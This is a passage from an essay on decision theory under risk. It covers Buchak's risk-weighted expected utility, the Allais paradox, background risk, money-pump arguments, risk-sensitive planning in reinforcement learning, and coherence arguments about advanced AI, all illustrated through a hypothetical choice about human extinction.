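So she keeps B and tries for A. With this risk function, she makes the same choice as long as B's utility is between about 33% and 83% of the way from C's to A's. Buchak (2017) gives the general condition in *Replies to Commentators*. The risk function must be convex, meaning that each extra percentage point of probability adds more weight than the one before, and the utilities must fall within a range that the risk function determines.

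If one draw from a lottery has probability p of reaching some level of utility, then p² is the probability that two independent draws both reach it. Nora's REU is therefore the average utility of the worse of two independent draws. This is quite severe caution. If her utility were proportional to money, she would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $299.

The fit doesn't prove that people who choose as Nora does weight outcomes by rank. The philosopher James Joyce has argued that two irrational tendencies could produce the same choices. People overvalue losses, and what they count as a loss depends partly on how the choice is described. For instance, if they are offered a million dollars for certain, ending up with nothing may feel like losing a million.

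Buchak accepts that this may be true of some people. She cites a 2003 study by Oliver that used health outcomes instead of money, in which 14 of 38 people chose in Allais's pattern. Seven of them explained both choices. Two gave reasons that suggest weighting by rank, two gave reasons like Joyce's, and three mixed them. Seven people are far too few to settle how common each explanation is, but the study suggests an assistant should ask Nora for her reasons before fitting a risk function to her choices.

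### What replaces independence

Buchak objects to a feature of Savage's theory that Ahmed, in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, calls global neutrality. Under global neutrality, improving the outcome in one possible situation by a fixed amount of utility always adds the same value to an option, whatever happens in the other situations.

Savage's lottery tickets show how Nora departs from this. Ticket 1 decides whether she gets C or B, depending on which option she took. In the safe pair, it is the worst of the hundred tickets if she gambles, so improving its outcome from C to B is worth 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199 to her. In the long-shot pair, 89 other tickets bring extinction anyway, so the same improvement raises her chance of reaching at least B from 10% to 11% and is worth only 0.11² − 0.10² = 0.0021. Ticket 1 counts more than nine times as much in the safe pair. Getting A instead of B on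 tickets 2 to 11 is worth 0.10² = 0.01 in both pairs, which outweighs the loss on ticket 1 only in the long-shot pair, so that is the only pair in which she gambles.

Buchak keeps completeness, transitivity and a form of continuity, but replaces independence with a weaker axiom called comonotonic tradeoff consistency. Two options are comonotonic if you can put the tickets in a single order that runs from worst to best under both. This axiom implies a restricted sure-thing principle. If two options give the same outcome on some tickets, you can replace that outcome in both with another without affecting the preference between them, provided that all the options, before and after the change, are comonotonic. Allais's options are not all comonotonic. Tickets 12 to 100 give a better outcome than ticket 1 if Nora gambles in the safe pair, but a worse one if she tries for B in the long-shot pair.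 The restricted principle therefore doesn't apply, and Nora doesn't break it.

REU also satisfies stochastic dominance, provided that r always rises with p. One lottery stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of utility and a better chance of reaching some level. Someone who follows REU never chooses the dominated lottery. Critics object, however, that a person who violates independence can abandon her own plans when a choice comes in stages.

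### Measuring utilities without expected utility

Nora would say that a chance of about 70.7% of A, with C otherwise, is exactly as good as B, because 0.707² × 2 is about 1. If the assistant assumed that she maximized expected utility, it would conclude that B is 70.7% of the way from C to A, when it is halfway. It would also wrongly predict that she takes the gamble in the safe pair.

Her answer depends on both what she thinks of the futures and what she thinks of risk. *What is risk aversion* describes the orthodox framework as equating risk aversion in money with diminishing utility, so the framework cannot represent a person who values each extra dollar equally but dislikes gambling.

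Under REU, an assistant can separate Nora's utilities from r by asking her about a coin. Suppose the coin brings a poor future on tails and a better one on heads. Nora says that improving the heads future from D to E would exactly make up for a certain deterioration on tails, and so would improving it from E to F. Both improvements have the weight r(0.5), so the steps from D to E and from E to F must be equal in utility, whatever r(0.5) is. With enough questions of this kind, the assistant can learn how all the steps compare. It can then work out r from questions like the one about B.

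Buchak proves a general version of this result. A review of her book, also titled *Risk and Rationality*, reports that anyone who satisfies her axioms has exactly one probability function, one risk function, and a utility function that is fixed except for the choice of zero and unit. Nora's utilities are therefore cardinal, although she doesn't maximize expected utility. The review also notes that the theorem shares some weaknesses with Savage's. For example, it assumes that a person has preferences over an implausibly rich set of options, and it can represent only degrees of belief that match the person's betting odds.

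### Weighting by how bad the outcome is

A rule can also give an outcome extra weight because it is bad in itself, however it compares with the other outcomes in the lottery. The economist Chew Soo Hong and Kenneth MacCrimmon proposed such a rule in 1979, and the philosophers Bottomley and Williamson defend it as a theory of rational choice in *Rational risk‐aversion* (2024). Under weighted-linear utility, each outcome x has a utility u(x) and a positive weight w(x), and the value of a lottery is

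[p₁·w(x₁)·u(x₁) + … + pₙ·w(xₙ)·u(xₙ)] / [p₁·w(x₁) + … + pₙ·w(xₙ)].

If all the weights are equal, this is expected utility. We get Nora's choices if we take Ruth's utilities (1 for A, 0.9 for B and 0 for C) and give extinction (C) a weight of 2 and the other futures a weight of 1. B is still worth 0.9, and the gamble in the safe pair is worth (0.89 × 0.9 + 0.10) / (0.89 + 0.10 + 0.02), or about 0.892, so she keeps B. In the long-shot pair, trying for A is worth 0.0526 and trying for B is worth 0.0524, so she narrowly prefers to try for A.

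Bottomley and Williamson's main argument against REU is that it can violate betweenness, the principle that if you find two lotteries equally good, you should find a coin toss between them just as good. Take Nora, with r(p) = p² and utilities of 0, 1 and 2. She finds B exactly as good as a 70.7% chance of A with C otherwise, so each has an REU of 1. If a coin decides between them, she has a 50% chance of B, about a 35.4% chance of A and about a 14.6% chance of C, which has an REU of only 0.854. She would give up a good deal to avoid the toss. Weighted-linear utility satisfies betweenness, because the value of a mixture is always a weighted average of the values of its parts.

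They also argue that attitudes to risk should be allowed to depend on the stakes. Someone might happily gamble for loose change but be very cautious with millions. Diminishing utility can produce some of this pattern, but r depends only on probabilities, so REU gives a 50% chance of a utility gain the same weight whether the gain is tiny or enormous. With weighted-linear utility, Nora can give almost equal weights to futures that differ slightly and a much higher weight to extinction. This seems to better describe somebody who dislikes risk mainly when it threatens humanity.

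The weights can't fall too steeply as outcomes improve, though. Suppose Nora lowered the weight of A to 0.8 and kept everything else the same. She would then value a 1% chance of B, with extinction otherwise, at about 0.0045, but the same gamble on A at only 0.0040, even though A is the better future.

A more serious difficulty for an assistant is that Nora's choices don't determine her utilities. Her ranking of lotteries stays the same if you multiply each weight by (1 + u) and change each utility to 2u / (1 + u). Her utility for B becomes about 0.947, and the weights become 2 for A, 1.9 for B and 2 for C, so extinction now has the same weight as a flourishing future. An assistant therefore couldn't find out whether she really counts extinction double by asking her about lotteries. Bottomley and Williamson could reply that she knows this about herself in some other way, but then the assistant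 has to trust her introspection, which Buchak's theory doesn't require.

### A sure thing inside an uncertain future

So far, B has been a single outcome with a fixed utility. But a government that keeps its policy doesn't know which future will follow, even if it is certain that humanity will get by modestly. There are many ways to get by modestly, and some are much better than others.

Under expected utility theory, you can replace all the versions of B with one outcome that has their average utility without changing any comparison, but you can't do this under REU. Suppose A, B and C are equally likely and Nora's utilities are 2, 1 and 0. The lottery scores (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 5/9. If you first combine B and C and give the combined outcome its own REU of 1/4, the lottery scores 1/4 + (1/3)² × 7/4 = 4/9. Combining them leaves out how bad C is and makes a low score more likely.

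Buchak accepts this and draws the consequence that REU applies only to outcomes that are valuable for their own sake. Anything whose value still depends on how events turn out is what she calls a sub-gamble, and a chooser has to break it down further. Whole futures are the natural place to stop. (Under weighted-linear utility, a sub-gamble's value and its average weight are enough to represent it, so an assistant wouldn't have to list every future separately.)

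The philosophers Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg argued in 2017 that REU applied in this way no longer explains Allais's choices. Winning a million dollars is itself a gamble, since the winner may still fall ill or lose the money. They therefore replaced each prize with a normal distribution centered on the prize's utility, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The prizes' utilities are again 0, 1 and 2, and r(p) = p². For Nora's futures, the results are as follows.

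| | Average utility | REU with fixed outcomes | REU with uncertain outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe pair: keep B | 1 | 1 | 0.887 |
| Safe pair: gamble | 1.09 | 0.9901 | 0.900 |
| Long-shot pair: try for B | 0.11 | 0.0121 | −0.079 |
| Long-shot pair: try for A | 0.20 | 0.02 | −0.073 |

Nora now prefers the gamble in the safe pair, as an expected utility maximizer with her utilities would. Her REU for a lottery is the average utility of the worse of two independent draws. The worse draw equals the average of the two minus half the gap between them, so her REU is the lottery's average utility minus half the average gap. When the outcomes are fixed, this deduction is zero for keeping B and about 0.10 for the gamble, which is more than the gamble's advantage of 0.09 in average utility. When they are uncertain, keeping B is risky too, and the deductions are about 0.113 and 0.190. The difference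 between them is then 0.078, which is less than the gamble's advantage.

Thoma and Weisberg tried other risk functions of the form r(p) = pˣ. With a standard deviation of 0.2 or more, they found no x that gives the Allais pattern. Raising x eventually makes the chooser prefer the safe option in the safe pair, but by then she also prefers the safer option in the long-shot pair. With a standard deviation of 0.1, values of x between about 2.05 and 2.9 give the pattern. But someone with so little uncertainty must be almost certain that a million dollars will leave her better off than she would expect to be without it. She must put the chance of the opposite below one in 10²², even though illness and accidents are far more likely than that.

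Nora's case is similar, even if we assume that extinction has no better or worse versions. With r(p) = p², she keeps B in the safe pair only if the standard deviation of B's utility is below about 0.09, or 9% of the difference in utility between extinction and B. Nobody can predict the value of humanity's whole future that precisely.

Nora is still averse to larger risks. With fixed outcomes, she considered a 70.7% chance of A, with extinction otherwise, as good as B. If A and B each have a standard deviation of 0.2 and extinction has none, that figure falls only to about 68.6%, while an expected-utility maximizer with her utilities would say 50%. The uncertainty about B is enough to change her mind about a 1% risk of extinction, but it is small compared with the uncertainty in a gamble where the chance of extinction is close to even. Thoma and Weisberg's argument therefore counts against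 REU as an explanation of the Allais pattern much more than against caution about extinction.

### Buchak's replies

Buchak first questions the numbers, since five million dollars probably has less than twice the utility of one million for most people. The Allais pattern is easier to obtain when the two utilities are closer. She also thinks the curves should be lopsided. A million dollars makes the worst possibilities much less likely, so the person who receives it will probably have a great life, with a small chance of a mediocre one. Someone who receives nothing will probably have an acceptable life, with a small chance of a great one. With lopsided curves, a utility ratio of 1.3 to 1 and r(p) = p², she obtains the pattern at a spread she gives as 0.17.

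In a 2020 rejoinder, Thoma and Weisberg pointed out that 0.17 is a parameter of the lopsided curve, not its standard deviation, which is only about 0.106, hardly more than the 0.1 that Buchak had agreed was too small. They also saw no reason for the asymmetry, since a million dollars makes the best possibilities more likely too. They seem to be right on both points, so this reply doesn't rescue the pattern.

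Buchak's other reply is that people who answer Allais's questions take them at face value. In a thought experiment about a runaway trolley, you are not supposed to say that you would jump onto the tracks. Likewise, someone who imagines getting a million dollars for certain is supposed to ignore the chance that it will ruin their life. So they are thinking about a choice between fixed outcomes, and REU fits their reasoning about it. She adds that experimenters have found the same pattern with health and grades, which are less obviously a means to an end than money is. If people really face the more complicated choice, in which the money might turn out badly, she says that they are misapplying good reasoning and that REU shouldn't fit their preferences.

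This is a reasonable defense of REU as an account of what people find attractive in the imaginary choice. Thoma and Weisberg answer that the rest of a person's life is uncertain even when the prize is good in itself, so real choices, the only kind an assistant makes, are never that simple. If Nora says she would keep B in the safe pair, the assistant should find out whether she was imagining one particular future or a policy with many possible results, because the right choice under her risk function differs between the two.

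### Small gambles against a large background

Thoma and Weisberg's uncertainty about each prize is an example of background risk, meaning uncertainty about the rest of the future that the present choice doesn't affect. Tarsney shows that background risk can make cautious people take small gambles whatever their attitude to risk, as long as they respect stochastic dominance.

His basic example is a choice between doing nothing and taking a gamble with an even chance of saving two lives or causing one death. On its own, the gamble doesn't dominate doing nothing, which guarantees that no one dies. If Nora's utility were proportional to lives, her REU for the gamble would be −1 + 0.25 × 3 = −0.25, so she would refuse it.

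Now suppose she cares about the total number of lives that go well in the world, and is very unsure how many there will be apart from this choice. For any number x, winning the gamble raises the total to at least x if the background total is up to two below x. Losing brings the total below x if the background total is less than one above x. Winning and losing are equally likely, and the helpful range is twice as wide as the harmful one. The gamble therefore raises her chance of reaching x unless the background probabilities change by more than a factor of two within a range of three lives. If they never change that fast, the gamble gives a better chance of reaching every total, so it dominates.

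This requires the background distribution to have heavy enough tails, meaning that extreme totals must not become unlikely too quickly. Tarsney takes a distribution that just meets the condition, with a 95% chance that the background total lies within 500 lives of its center. He keeps the chance of causing one death at 50% and varies the chance of saving two lives. The gamble has a positive average when the chance of saving two is above 25%, and it dominates when that chance is above about 25.2%, which leaves almost no room for risk aversion.

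Someone who respects stochastic dominance has more freedom to refuse a gamble when its benefit is large and unlikely. If the gamble could save 2,000 lives instead of two, its average is positive when the chance of success is above 0.025%, but it doesn't dominate the alternative until that chance is about 0.3%. Between those figures, they may still turn it down. Tarsney regards this as an advantage, because people seem to be free to refuse tiny chances of astronomical benefits. More background uncertainty narrows the range in which they may refuse.

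He gives several reasons to think that the actual background has heavy tails. Nobody knows an upper limit on the size of the universe, so nobody can rule out enormous amounts of good or bad in it. Anyone who gives even a small probability to a heavy-tailed distribution also has a heavy-tailed distribution overall, because the heavy-tailed one dominates at the extremes.

If the tails are thin, as with a bell curve, some extremely cautious people can keep refusing. Suppose someone's utility for v lives is −exp(−v/2). She has constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), meaning that her willingness to take a bet doesn't depend on how much she already has. She refuses Tarsney's basic gamble, and adding the independent background doesn't change her choice, because it multiplies the expected utilities of both options by the same factor. With Tarsney's heavier tails, both options have an expected utility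 of minus infinity, so she can't use expected utility to rank them.

Nora's refusal is much easier to overturn. Even with a bell curve whose standard deviation is just 10 lives, the basic gamble adds only about 0.06 to her deduction for spread, compared with 0.75 when she considers it on its own. She accepts the gamble because its average benefit of 0.5 lives is now larger than the added deduction.

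Two of Tarsney's assumptions limit what this means for choices about humanity's future. The background has to be independent of the choice, and its value has to add to the value of whatever the choice brings about. Both are plausible for a decision about a medical program, but extinction would remove most of the future that made the background to that decision so uncertain. If Nora cares mainly about humanity, little background uncertainty would remain compared with what is at stake. Background risk could make her risk-neutral about extinction only if she also cared, in the same additive way, about what happens elsewhere in the universe.

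### Many people making the same choice

Hayden Wilkinson (2022) reaches a similar conclusion in *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?*, starting from evidential decision theory. On this theory, you should judge an option by everything that choosing it is evidence for, including things it doesn't cause. If the universe contains a vast number of people who think roughly as you do and face similar choices, your choosing a gamble is evidence that many of them choose it too. You should therefore compare many repetitions of the gamble with many repetitions of the safe option.

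One of his examples compares saving one person for certain with a 1 in 37 chance of saving 38. The gamble saves slightly more people on average, but its REU is only 38/37², or about 0.03, if r(p) = p² and utility is proportional to lives saved. Over enough independent repetitions, the average number of people saved per gamble is almost certain to be close to 38/37, and nearly every cautious person then prefers the gambles.

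The necessary number of repetitions may be large. Wilkinson suggests that 1,000 would be enough for both an expected-utility maximizer whose utility is the square root of lives saved and someone with r(p) = p². This is right for the square root, but with r(p) = p², 1,000 gambles have an REU of only about 917, compared with 1,000 for the safe option. It takes about 16,500 repetitions for the gambles to have the higher REU. The mistake doesn't damage his argument much, because even 16,500 is a small number if the universe is as large as cosmologists believe.

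Wilkinson admits that some attitudes to risk can still favor the safe option after any finite number of repetitions. CARA is one, because someone with it evaluates each repetition the same way however many others there are. Another is a risk function that jumps when p reaches 1, which gives certainty a special value. But he thinks the universe may well be infinite and contain infinitely many people whose choices resemble yours. In that case, a principle he adopts for comparing infinite worlds implies that if the gamble has the higher average, repeating it everywhere is certain to turn out better than repeating the safe option, so anyone with a sensible attitude to risk would choose the gamble.

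The argument depends on evidential decision theory, which many philosophers reject, and on the assumption that benefits to distant strangers count as much as benefits here and add up. For a choice like Nora's, the repetitions would also have to include other civilizations deciding whether to risk their own extinction. If she cares about all of them equally, then taking the gamble means that some die out and more flourish, with hardly any risk to the total. If she cares especially about humanity, only one draw matters to her, and she can be as cautious about it as before.

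## The Allais choice made in two stages

Nora makes each of Allais's choices in a single step, but decisions about the future usually come in stages. Someone who violates independence may make a plan and then no longer want to follow it when the time comes. In 1968, the decision theorist Howard Raiffa split Allais's problem into two stages to argue against the usual choices, as Lotito recounts in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*.

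To split the safe pair into two stages, suppose the government can test the new technology before deciding whether to permit it. There is an 89% chance that the technology turns out to be useless, in which case B follows whatever the government does. Otherwise, the government chooses between B for certain and a gamble with a 10/11 chance of A and a 1/11 chance of C. Before the test, a plan to gamble has the same chances of A, B and C as the gamble in the safe pair. Nora's utilities are again 0 for C, 1 for B and 2 for A, and her risk function is r(p) = p².

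| | REU of keeping B | REU of the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 1 | 0.9901 |
| After the test, if the technology works | 1 | 1.653 |

Before the test, Nora wants to keep B. If the technology turns out to work, she wants to gamble, even though she had already allowed for that possibility. Before the test, she gives the risk of extinction about twice as much weight as the chance of A. Afterward, she gives the risk of extinction a weight of 0.174 and the chance of A a weight of 0.826.

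This is called dynamic inconsistency. Ruth and Tom never face it, because the 89% chance of B adds the same amount to both of their options. Anyone who chooses in Allais's pattern makes different plans in the two pairs but the same choice after the test, so they will face it in one of the pairs unless they are indifferent between B and the gamble. Uncertainty about how good B would be can remove Nora's conflict in this tree, as it removed the Allais pattern, but a risk function other than r(p) = p will produce a conflict in some other tree.

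### Paying to be bound and refusing to know

Nora could plan to keep B and then gamble anyway, which Lotito calls myopic or naive choice. She could instead predict what she will do and rule out any plan she won't follow, which is sophisticated choice. Lotito's example is a person who would most like to try an addictive drug and then stop, but who doesn't try it if he knows he wouldn't stop.

A sophisticated Nora knows that she will gamble if the technology works, so her prospects are worth 0.9901 to her. If she could bind herself to keep B, they would be worth 1. She would give up to 0.0099 of utility in every outcome to bind herself, even though the choice will probably never come up. If her utility is proportional to lives and B contains 50 billion of them, that is up to 495 million lives.

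She would also refuse the test. If the government decides without it, she keeps B and has an REU of 1, but if it runs the test first, she has only 0.9901. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that someone who maximizes expected utility never expects to do worse by looking at free information before choosing. Such a person can always ignore what they learn, but Nora can't rely on herself to do so. She would accept a test that revealed the exact result of the gamble in advance, because she could then take A when it was going to turn out well and B otherwise, giving her an REU of 1.01. The test she refuses can show that the gamble is available, but not how it will end. An assistant that served her faithfully might therefore skip a cheap, informative test of a dangerous technology, which seems a bad result for a rule meant to express caution.

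### Hammond's argument from decision trees

The economist Peter Hammond thinks that conflicts like Nora's show that rational people must satisfy independence. Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, considers a rule that names at least one acceptable option at every choice point of a decision tree. His main premises are these:

- Consequentialism: if two trees make the same lotteries over consequences available, acceptable behavior leads to the same lotteries in both, whatever the shape of the trees.
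- Consistency: at any choice point, you choose as you would if the rest of the tree were a new problem.
- Unrestricted domain: the rule applies to every finite tree, with any of the consequences at the end of any branch.

Suppose you would choose X over Y. The unrestricted domain guarantees that, for any Z and p, there is a tree in which you get Z with probability 1 − p and otherwise choose between X and Y. By consistency, you would choose X at that point, so the tree as a whole gives you the lottery pX + (1 − p)Z. By consequentialism, you must also choose this lottery over pY + (1 − p)Z when you pick between the two at the start, which is what independence requires. The three premises also imply completeness and transitivity. Hammond gets expected utility by adding continuity, the condition that a small change in the chances can't suddenly make an acceptable option unacceptable.

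Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, restates the argument in terms of regret. He means regret over a mistake the person could have foreseen, like that of Savage's man who overpays for a car radio, rather than disappointment at bad luck.

Hammond allows consequences to include anything that ought to affect the decision, even regret. When the consequences are whole futures, this makes the unrestricted domain harder to accept. A future in which humanity dies out after turning down a guaranteed B can't be at the end of a branch where nobody was offered B. If Nora is right that such an extinction is worse than other extinctions, some of the trees Hammond needs are impossible.

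### Gustafsson's money pump

A money pump is a series of trades that leaves someone paying for what they could have kept for free. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) uses such trades to defend every axiom of expected utility theory, though he admits that his argument for continuity falls slightly short. His pump for independence works on Nora's decision tree.

Nora starts with a policy that guarantees B. An exploiter offers to exchange it for a guarantee of B⁻, a slightly worse future with a utility of 0.995. If she declines and the technology works, he will offer her the gamble in exchange for B. She knows this from the start and foresees that she would accept the gamble, so declining the first offer is worth 0.9901 to her. She therefore takes B⁻, although she could have kept B by declining both offers.

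To conclude that Nora is irrational, Gustafsson needs several premises:

- Decision-tree separability: only the parts of the tree that you can still reach affect which options are rational.
- Backward induction: you predict your later choices and take them into account, at least at points that you can reach without having made an irrational choice.
- A small price: if you prefer one lottery to another, there is a slightly worse version of it that you still prefer to the other.
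- Unexploitability: if you know the whole set-up, you don't pay an exploiter for something that you could keep by turning down all his offers.
- Invulnerability: your preferences are irrational if, in some possible situation, they would lead you to violate a requirement like these. (The set-up of the pump must also be possible.)

Some versions of backward induction are controversial because they assume that people will choose rationally even after making a mistake. Gustafsson avoids this assumption here, because the pump ends as soon as Nora makes the choice that backward induction recommends.

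He has another pump that works directly on the Allais pattern, however the person ranks B against the gamble. A fair coin decides which of Allais's choices Nora faces. If it lands heads, she starts with the try for B in the long-shot pair. If it lands tails, she starts with the gamble in the safe pair. Either way, she would pay a little to switch. Her overall chances are 5% for A, 50% for B and 45% for C whether she switches in both cases or in neither, so she would be paying for nothing. Once she foresees this, she prefers to pay a smaller amount in advance to keep the options she started with. The pump needs one more premise, that a lottery is worse if it has the same chances and every prize is slightly worse. Buchak accepts this, since REU satisfies stochastic dominance.

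### Letting past risks count

The economist Mark Machina would let Nora keep B after the test. In Machina (1989), *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, his answer is that a risk she has borne still matters when it hasn't come true. Nora should judge her remaining options as parts of the lottery that she originally faced, including the 89% chance that the technology was useless. Keeping B then still beats the gamble by 1 to 0.9901, so she has no reason to change her plan. Machina rejects Hammond's consistency and Gustafsson's separability. (Economists often call the premise he rejects "consequentialism", although Hammond uses that word for a different one.)

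His best-known example is a mother who has one treat and two children. She would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child outright. If the coin favors Abigail, the mother would rather give her the treat than toss again, though before the toss she preferred the reverse. Gustafsson replies that Abigail getting the treat fairly is a different outcome from Abigail getting it unfairly. That seems right, but it doesn't help Nora unless the extinction in her gamble is also worse for having been avoidable.

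Edward McClennen rejects separability too. His resolute chooser adopts the plan that looks best at the start and then carries it out, even if she would otherwise prefer to do something else. Gustafsson objects to four explanations of how she does this. If she still prefers the gamble, all things considered, she is acting against her own preference. If adopting the plan has changed her preference, she has avoided the pump only by giving up the preferences that he calls irrational. If the plan has made it impossible for her to gamble, she has bound herself, which wasn't an option in the tree. And if she values keeping to a plan for its own sake, he sees no reason why an old decision should matter once the reasons for it are gone.

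These objections are convincing against someone who has to force herself to keep B, but weaker against Machina's version of Nora, who prefers B. Gustafsson would say that letting risks she no longer faces affect her choice is like honoring sunk costs. But Nora's caution was always about the whole lottery, so whether this is a mistake is the question that divided Allais and Samuelson. Thoma (2018) argues similarly in *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* that if people care about the riskiness of their prospects for its own sake, ending up with less money doesn't prove that they have failed by their own standards. If they care only about outcomes, they can avoid the bad sequences of choices without satisfying independence.

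Machina's reply is hard to apply because someone has to decide where the lottery began. Nora keeps B if she counts the chance that the technology was useless, and gambles if she starts from the result of the test. Humanity has already survived other risks, and her risk function doesn't specify how many of them an assistant should include. Hill (2020) partly answers this for theories of choice with unknown probabilities. He argues that economists have misformulated dynamic consistency, because it should apply to the contingencies that a person actually plans for. On this view, Nora's lottery would begin where her planning did, but two people with the same attitudes could then choose differently because one started planning earlier.

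According to Gustafsson, Buchak replies that Nora can't be blamed for missing an outcome that was never in her power. At the start, she can't make her later self keep B, so keeping B for free isn't available to her. She does the best she can by planning ahead, even if she has to pay. This reply rejects the unexploitability premise as Gustafsson uses it. It also rejects Hammond's consequentialism, since what a sophisticated chooser ends up with depends on the shape of the decision tree. Gustafsson answers that only Nora's own preferences put the better outcome out of reach. He has a point, but an assistant that can hold Nora to her plan would remove the problem. To do that, it would have to refuse her when she asked for the gamble after the test.

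### What step-by-step planning can handle

Programmers face the same difficulty. In reinforcement learning, a machine learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, and most of its methods rely on an equation that the mathematician Richard Bellman introduced in the 1950s:

V(s) = max over actions a of [r(s, a) + γ·Σ P(s′ | s, a)·V(s′)].

Here r is the reward for the current step, not a risk function, P gives the chances of the next state s′, and γ is a discount factor, which reduces the weight of later rewards if it is below 1. V(s) is the value of acting as well as possible from state s onward. The machine can calculate V for the last states first and work backward. This is sophisticated choice, and it finds the best plan only if the best action in a state doesn't depend on what might have happened elsewhere.

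In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out which goals fit this format. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that every goal amounts to maximizing the expected sum of some reward. They considered preferences over lotteries whose prizes are finite histories. If the preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, a suitable reward always exists. The reward for each step is how much that step raises the utility of the history so far, but computing it may require remembering the whole history.

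For a reward that depends only on the latest step, a fifth axiom is necessary, which they call temporal γ-indifference. If you add the same step t to the beginning of two histories, the difference in utility between them must shrink by a factor γ(t), between 0 and 1, that depends only on t. They prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if utility has the form

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(h).

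Someone can satisfy independence and still break the fifth axiom. Suppose a person's utility is the square root of the number of lives saved. Going from 0 lives to 1 adds as much utility as going from 1 to 4. If an earlier step saved one life, the same two improvements go from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 5, and they add 0.41 and 0.82. Their relative value therefore depends on the past. *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) describes the usual remedy, which is to store the total reward so far as part of the state. This lets the machine work backward again.

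Exponential utility doesn't need this remedy when there is no discounting. The score of a lottery over total reward X is −(1/λ)·log E[exp(−λX)], where E is the average and a higher λ means more caution. As λ approaches 0, the score approaches the average reward, and as λ grows without limit, it approaches the worst case. This is the CARA attitude to total reward, so rewards already collected can't change the choice. According to *Deep Hedging* (2022), exponential utility is the only utility besides the plain average that lets a planner work backward in this way. *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021) finds it the most common risk measure in research on such systems, but warns that it may not fit a given user's preferences. It would be a poor fit for a user whose caution depends on how much reward is already secured.

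Discounting makes the method fail even for exponential utility. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for only about 35% as much as an immediate one, so the machine should be less cautious about it. The best action can then depend on the date as well as the state. *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (2026) uses an older formulation that applies the same caution at every stage, and proves that learning algorithms based on it converge. *Finite-Time Analysis of Discounted Exponential-Utility Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats that formulation as a tractable substitute for the original goal in certain problems.

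Nora's preferences are harder to handle, because they violate independence itself. Remembering the past doesn't help, since after the test she cares about a branch she didn't take. If a planner gave her choice point its REU of 1.653 and worked backward, it would score the gamble at 1 + 0.11² × 0.653, or about 1.008. It would choose the gamble over keeping B, although the REU of the whole plan is only 0.9901.

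Engineers sometimes accept this kind of result deliberately by using nested risk measures, which apply caution separately at each stage. *Risk-averse autonomous systems* describes these measures as increasingly popular. Using them amounts to denying the premise that a two-stage lottery is equivalent to a single draw with the same chances. The economists Grant, Kajii and Polak also give up this premise. The drawback is that a policy's score depends on how many stages the programmer divides it into.

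A planner can respect Nora's original ranking if it chooses the whole plan at once. *Minimizing Spectral Risk Measures Applied to Markov Decision Processes* (2020) covers cautious rules that, like hers, weight outcomes by rank. Its method searches over ordinary utility functions and works backward to find the best policy for each one. In Nora's case, a suitable function rises from C to B and is flat from B to A. A planner that maximizes the average of this function keeps B after the test, because A is worth no more to it than B. But the planner has to keep using the same function. If it repeated the search after the test, it would find a different one and gamble. The method is therefore a form of resolute choice.

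### Must an advanced AI maximize expected utility?

Some writers on AI safety use money pumps to argue that a sufficiently capable AI will maximize expected utility, because an AI that violated the axioms would lose resources to anyone who noticed. The philosopher Adam Bales (2023) concludes in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* that this argument fails. An AI's preferences may make it exploitable in some possible situation that it never meets. Gustafsson's invulnerability premise implies that such preferences are irrational, but it gives no reason to expect that anyone will exploit the AI.

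The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects in *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023) that the theorems people cite don't mention exploitation. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for example, doesn't prove that an agent without a utility function will lose anything. Thornley mainly disputes completeness, the requirement that an agent be able to compare any two options, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also reject. An agent that can't compare some options can avoid being money-pumped if it never chooses an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that writing a goal as a reward function already rules out incomparable options.

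The crucial premise in the argument for independence is separability, and an AI's designers can decide whether it holds for the AI. Gustafsson doubts that a person can rationally carry out a plan she no longer prefers, but a machine can execute a policy chosen at the start. *On Money-Pump Arguments* uses this objection to defend updateless agents, which choose a policy as if they had learned nothing and then follow it whatever they observe. Such an agent could have Nora's risk function without ever paying to be bound or refusing a free test.

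Developers would still have a reason to remove Nora's pattern from a machine that replans at every step, because turning down useful information makes a system worse at almost any task. They could make the machine satisfy independence or make it keep to its policy, and we can't predict from the money-pump argument which they will choose.

Learning that an AI maximized the expected value of something would also tell us little. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, point out that any fixed rule that picks one action in each state maximizes reward if the machine gets +1 for following the rule and −1 for departing from it. Even a thermostat maximizes reward in this sense. To predict what an advanced AI would do with humanity's future, we would need to know what its utility function rewards, which the axioms don't specify.

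## Accepting a risk of extinction for a much richer future

In January 2022, the economist Tyler Cowen described a bet to Sam Bankman-Fried, who then ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The bet has a 51% chance of creating a second Earth somewhere else and a 49% chance of making everything disappear. A player who wins can play again, double or nothing. Ten wins in a row would produce 1,024 Earths, but the chance of that is about 0.12%, so the expected number of Earths after ten rounds is about 1.22.

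In the transcript of *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)* (Conversations with Tyler, 2022), Bankman-Fried considered himself a fairly pure utilitarian in the tradition of Jeremy Bentham, who judged actions by the total happiness they produce. He felt "very strongly" that such a person should be risk-neutral about social welfare. When Cowen asked if he would play and keep playing, he replied, "With one caveat." The two Earths must not interact, because humanity might have settled the second one eventually, in which case copying the first wouldn't really double the value. Cowen granted this but objected that repeated play would lead to nonexistence. Bankman-Fried answered that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence." He never explicitly said yes, but he didn't name a point at which he would stop.

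If every additional life adds the same utility, each round multiplies expected utility by 1.02, however many Earths are at stake. Stopping after eleven rounds is therefore better than stopping after ten, stopping after twelve is better still, and so on, so no stopping point is best. But someone who never stops is certain to lose everything eventually, so always playing another round is worse than never playing.

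### Refusing the bet within expected utility

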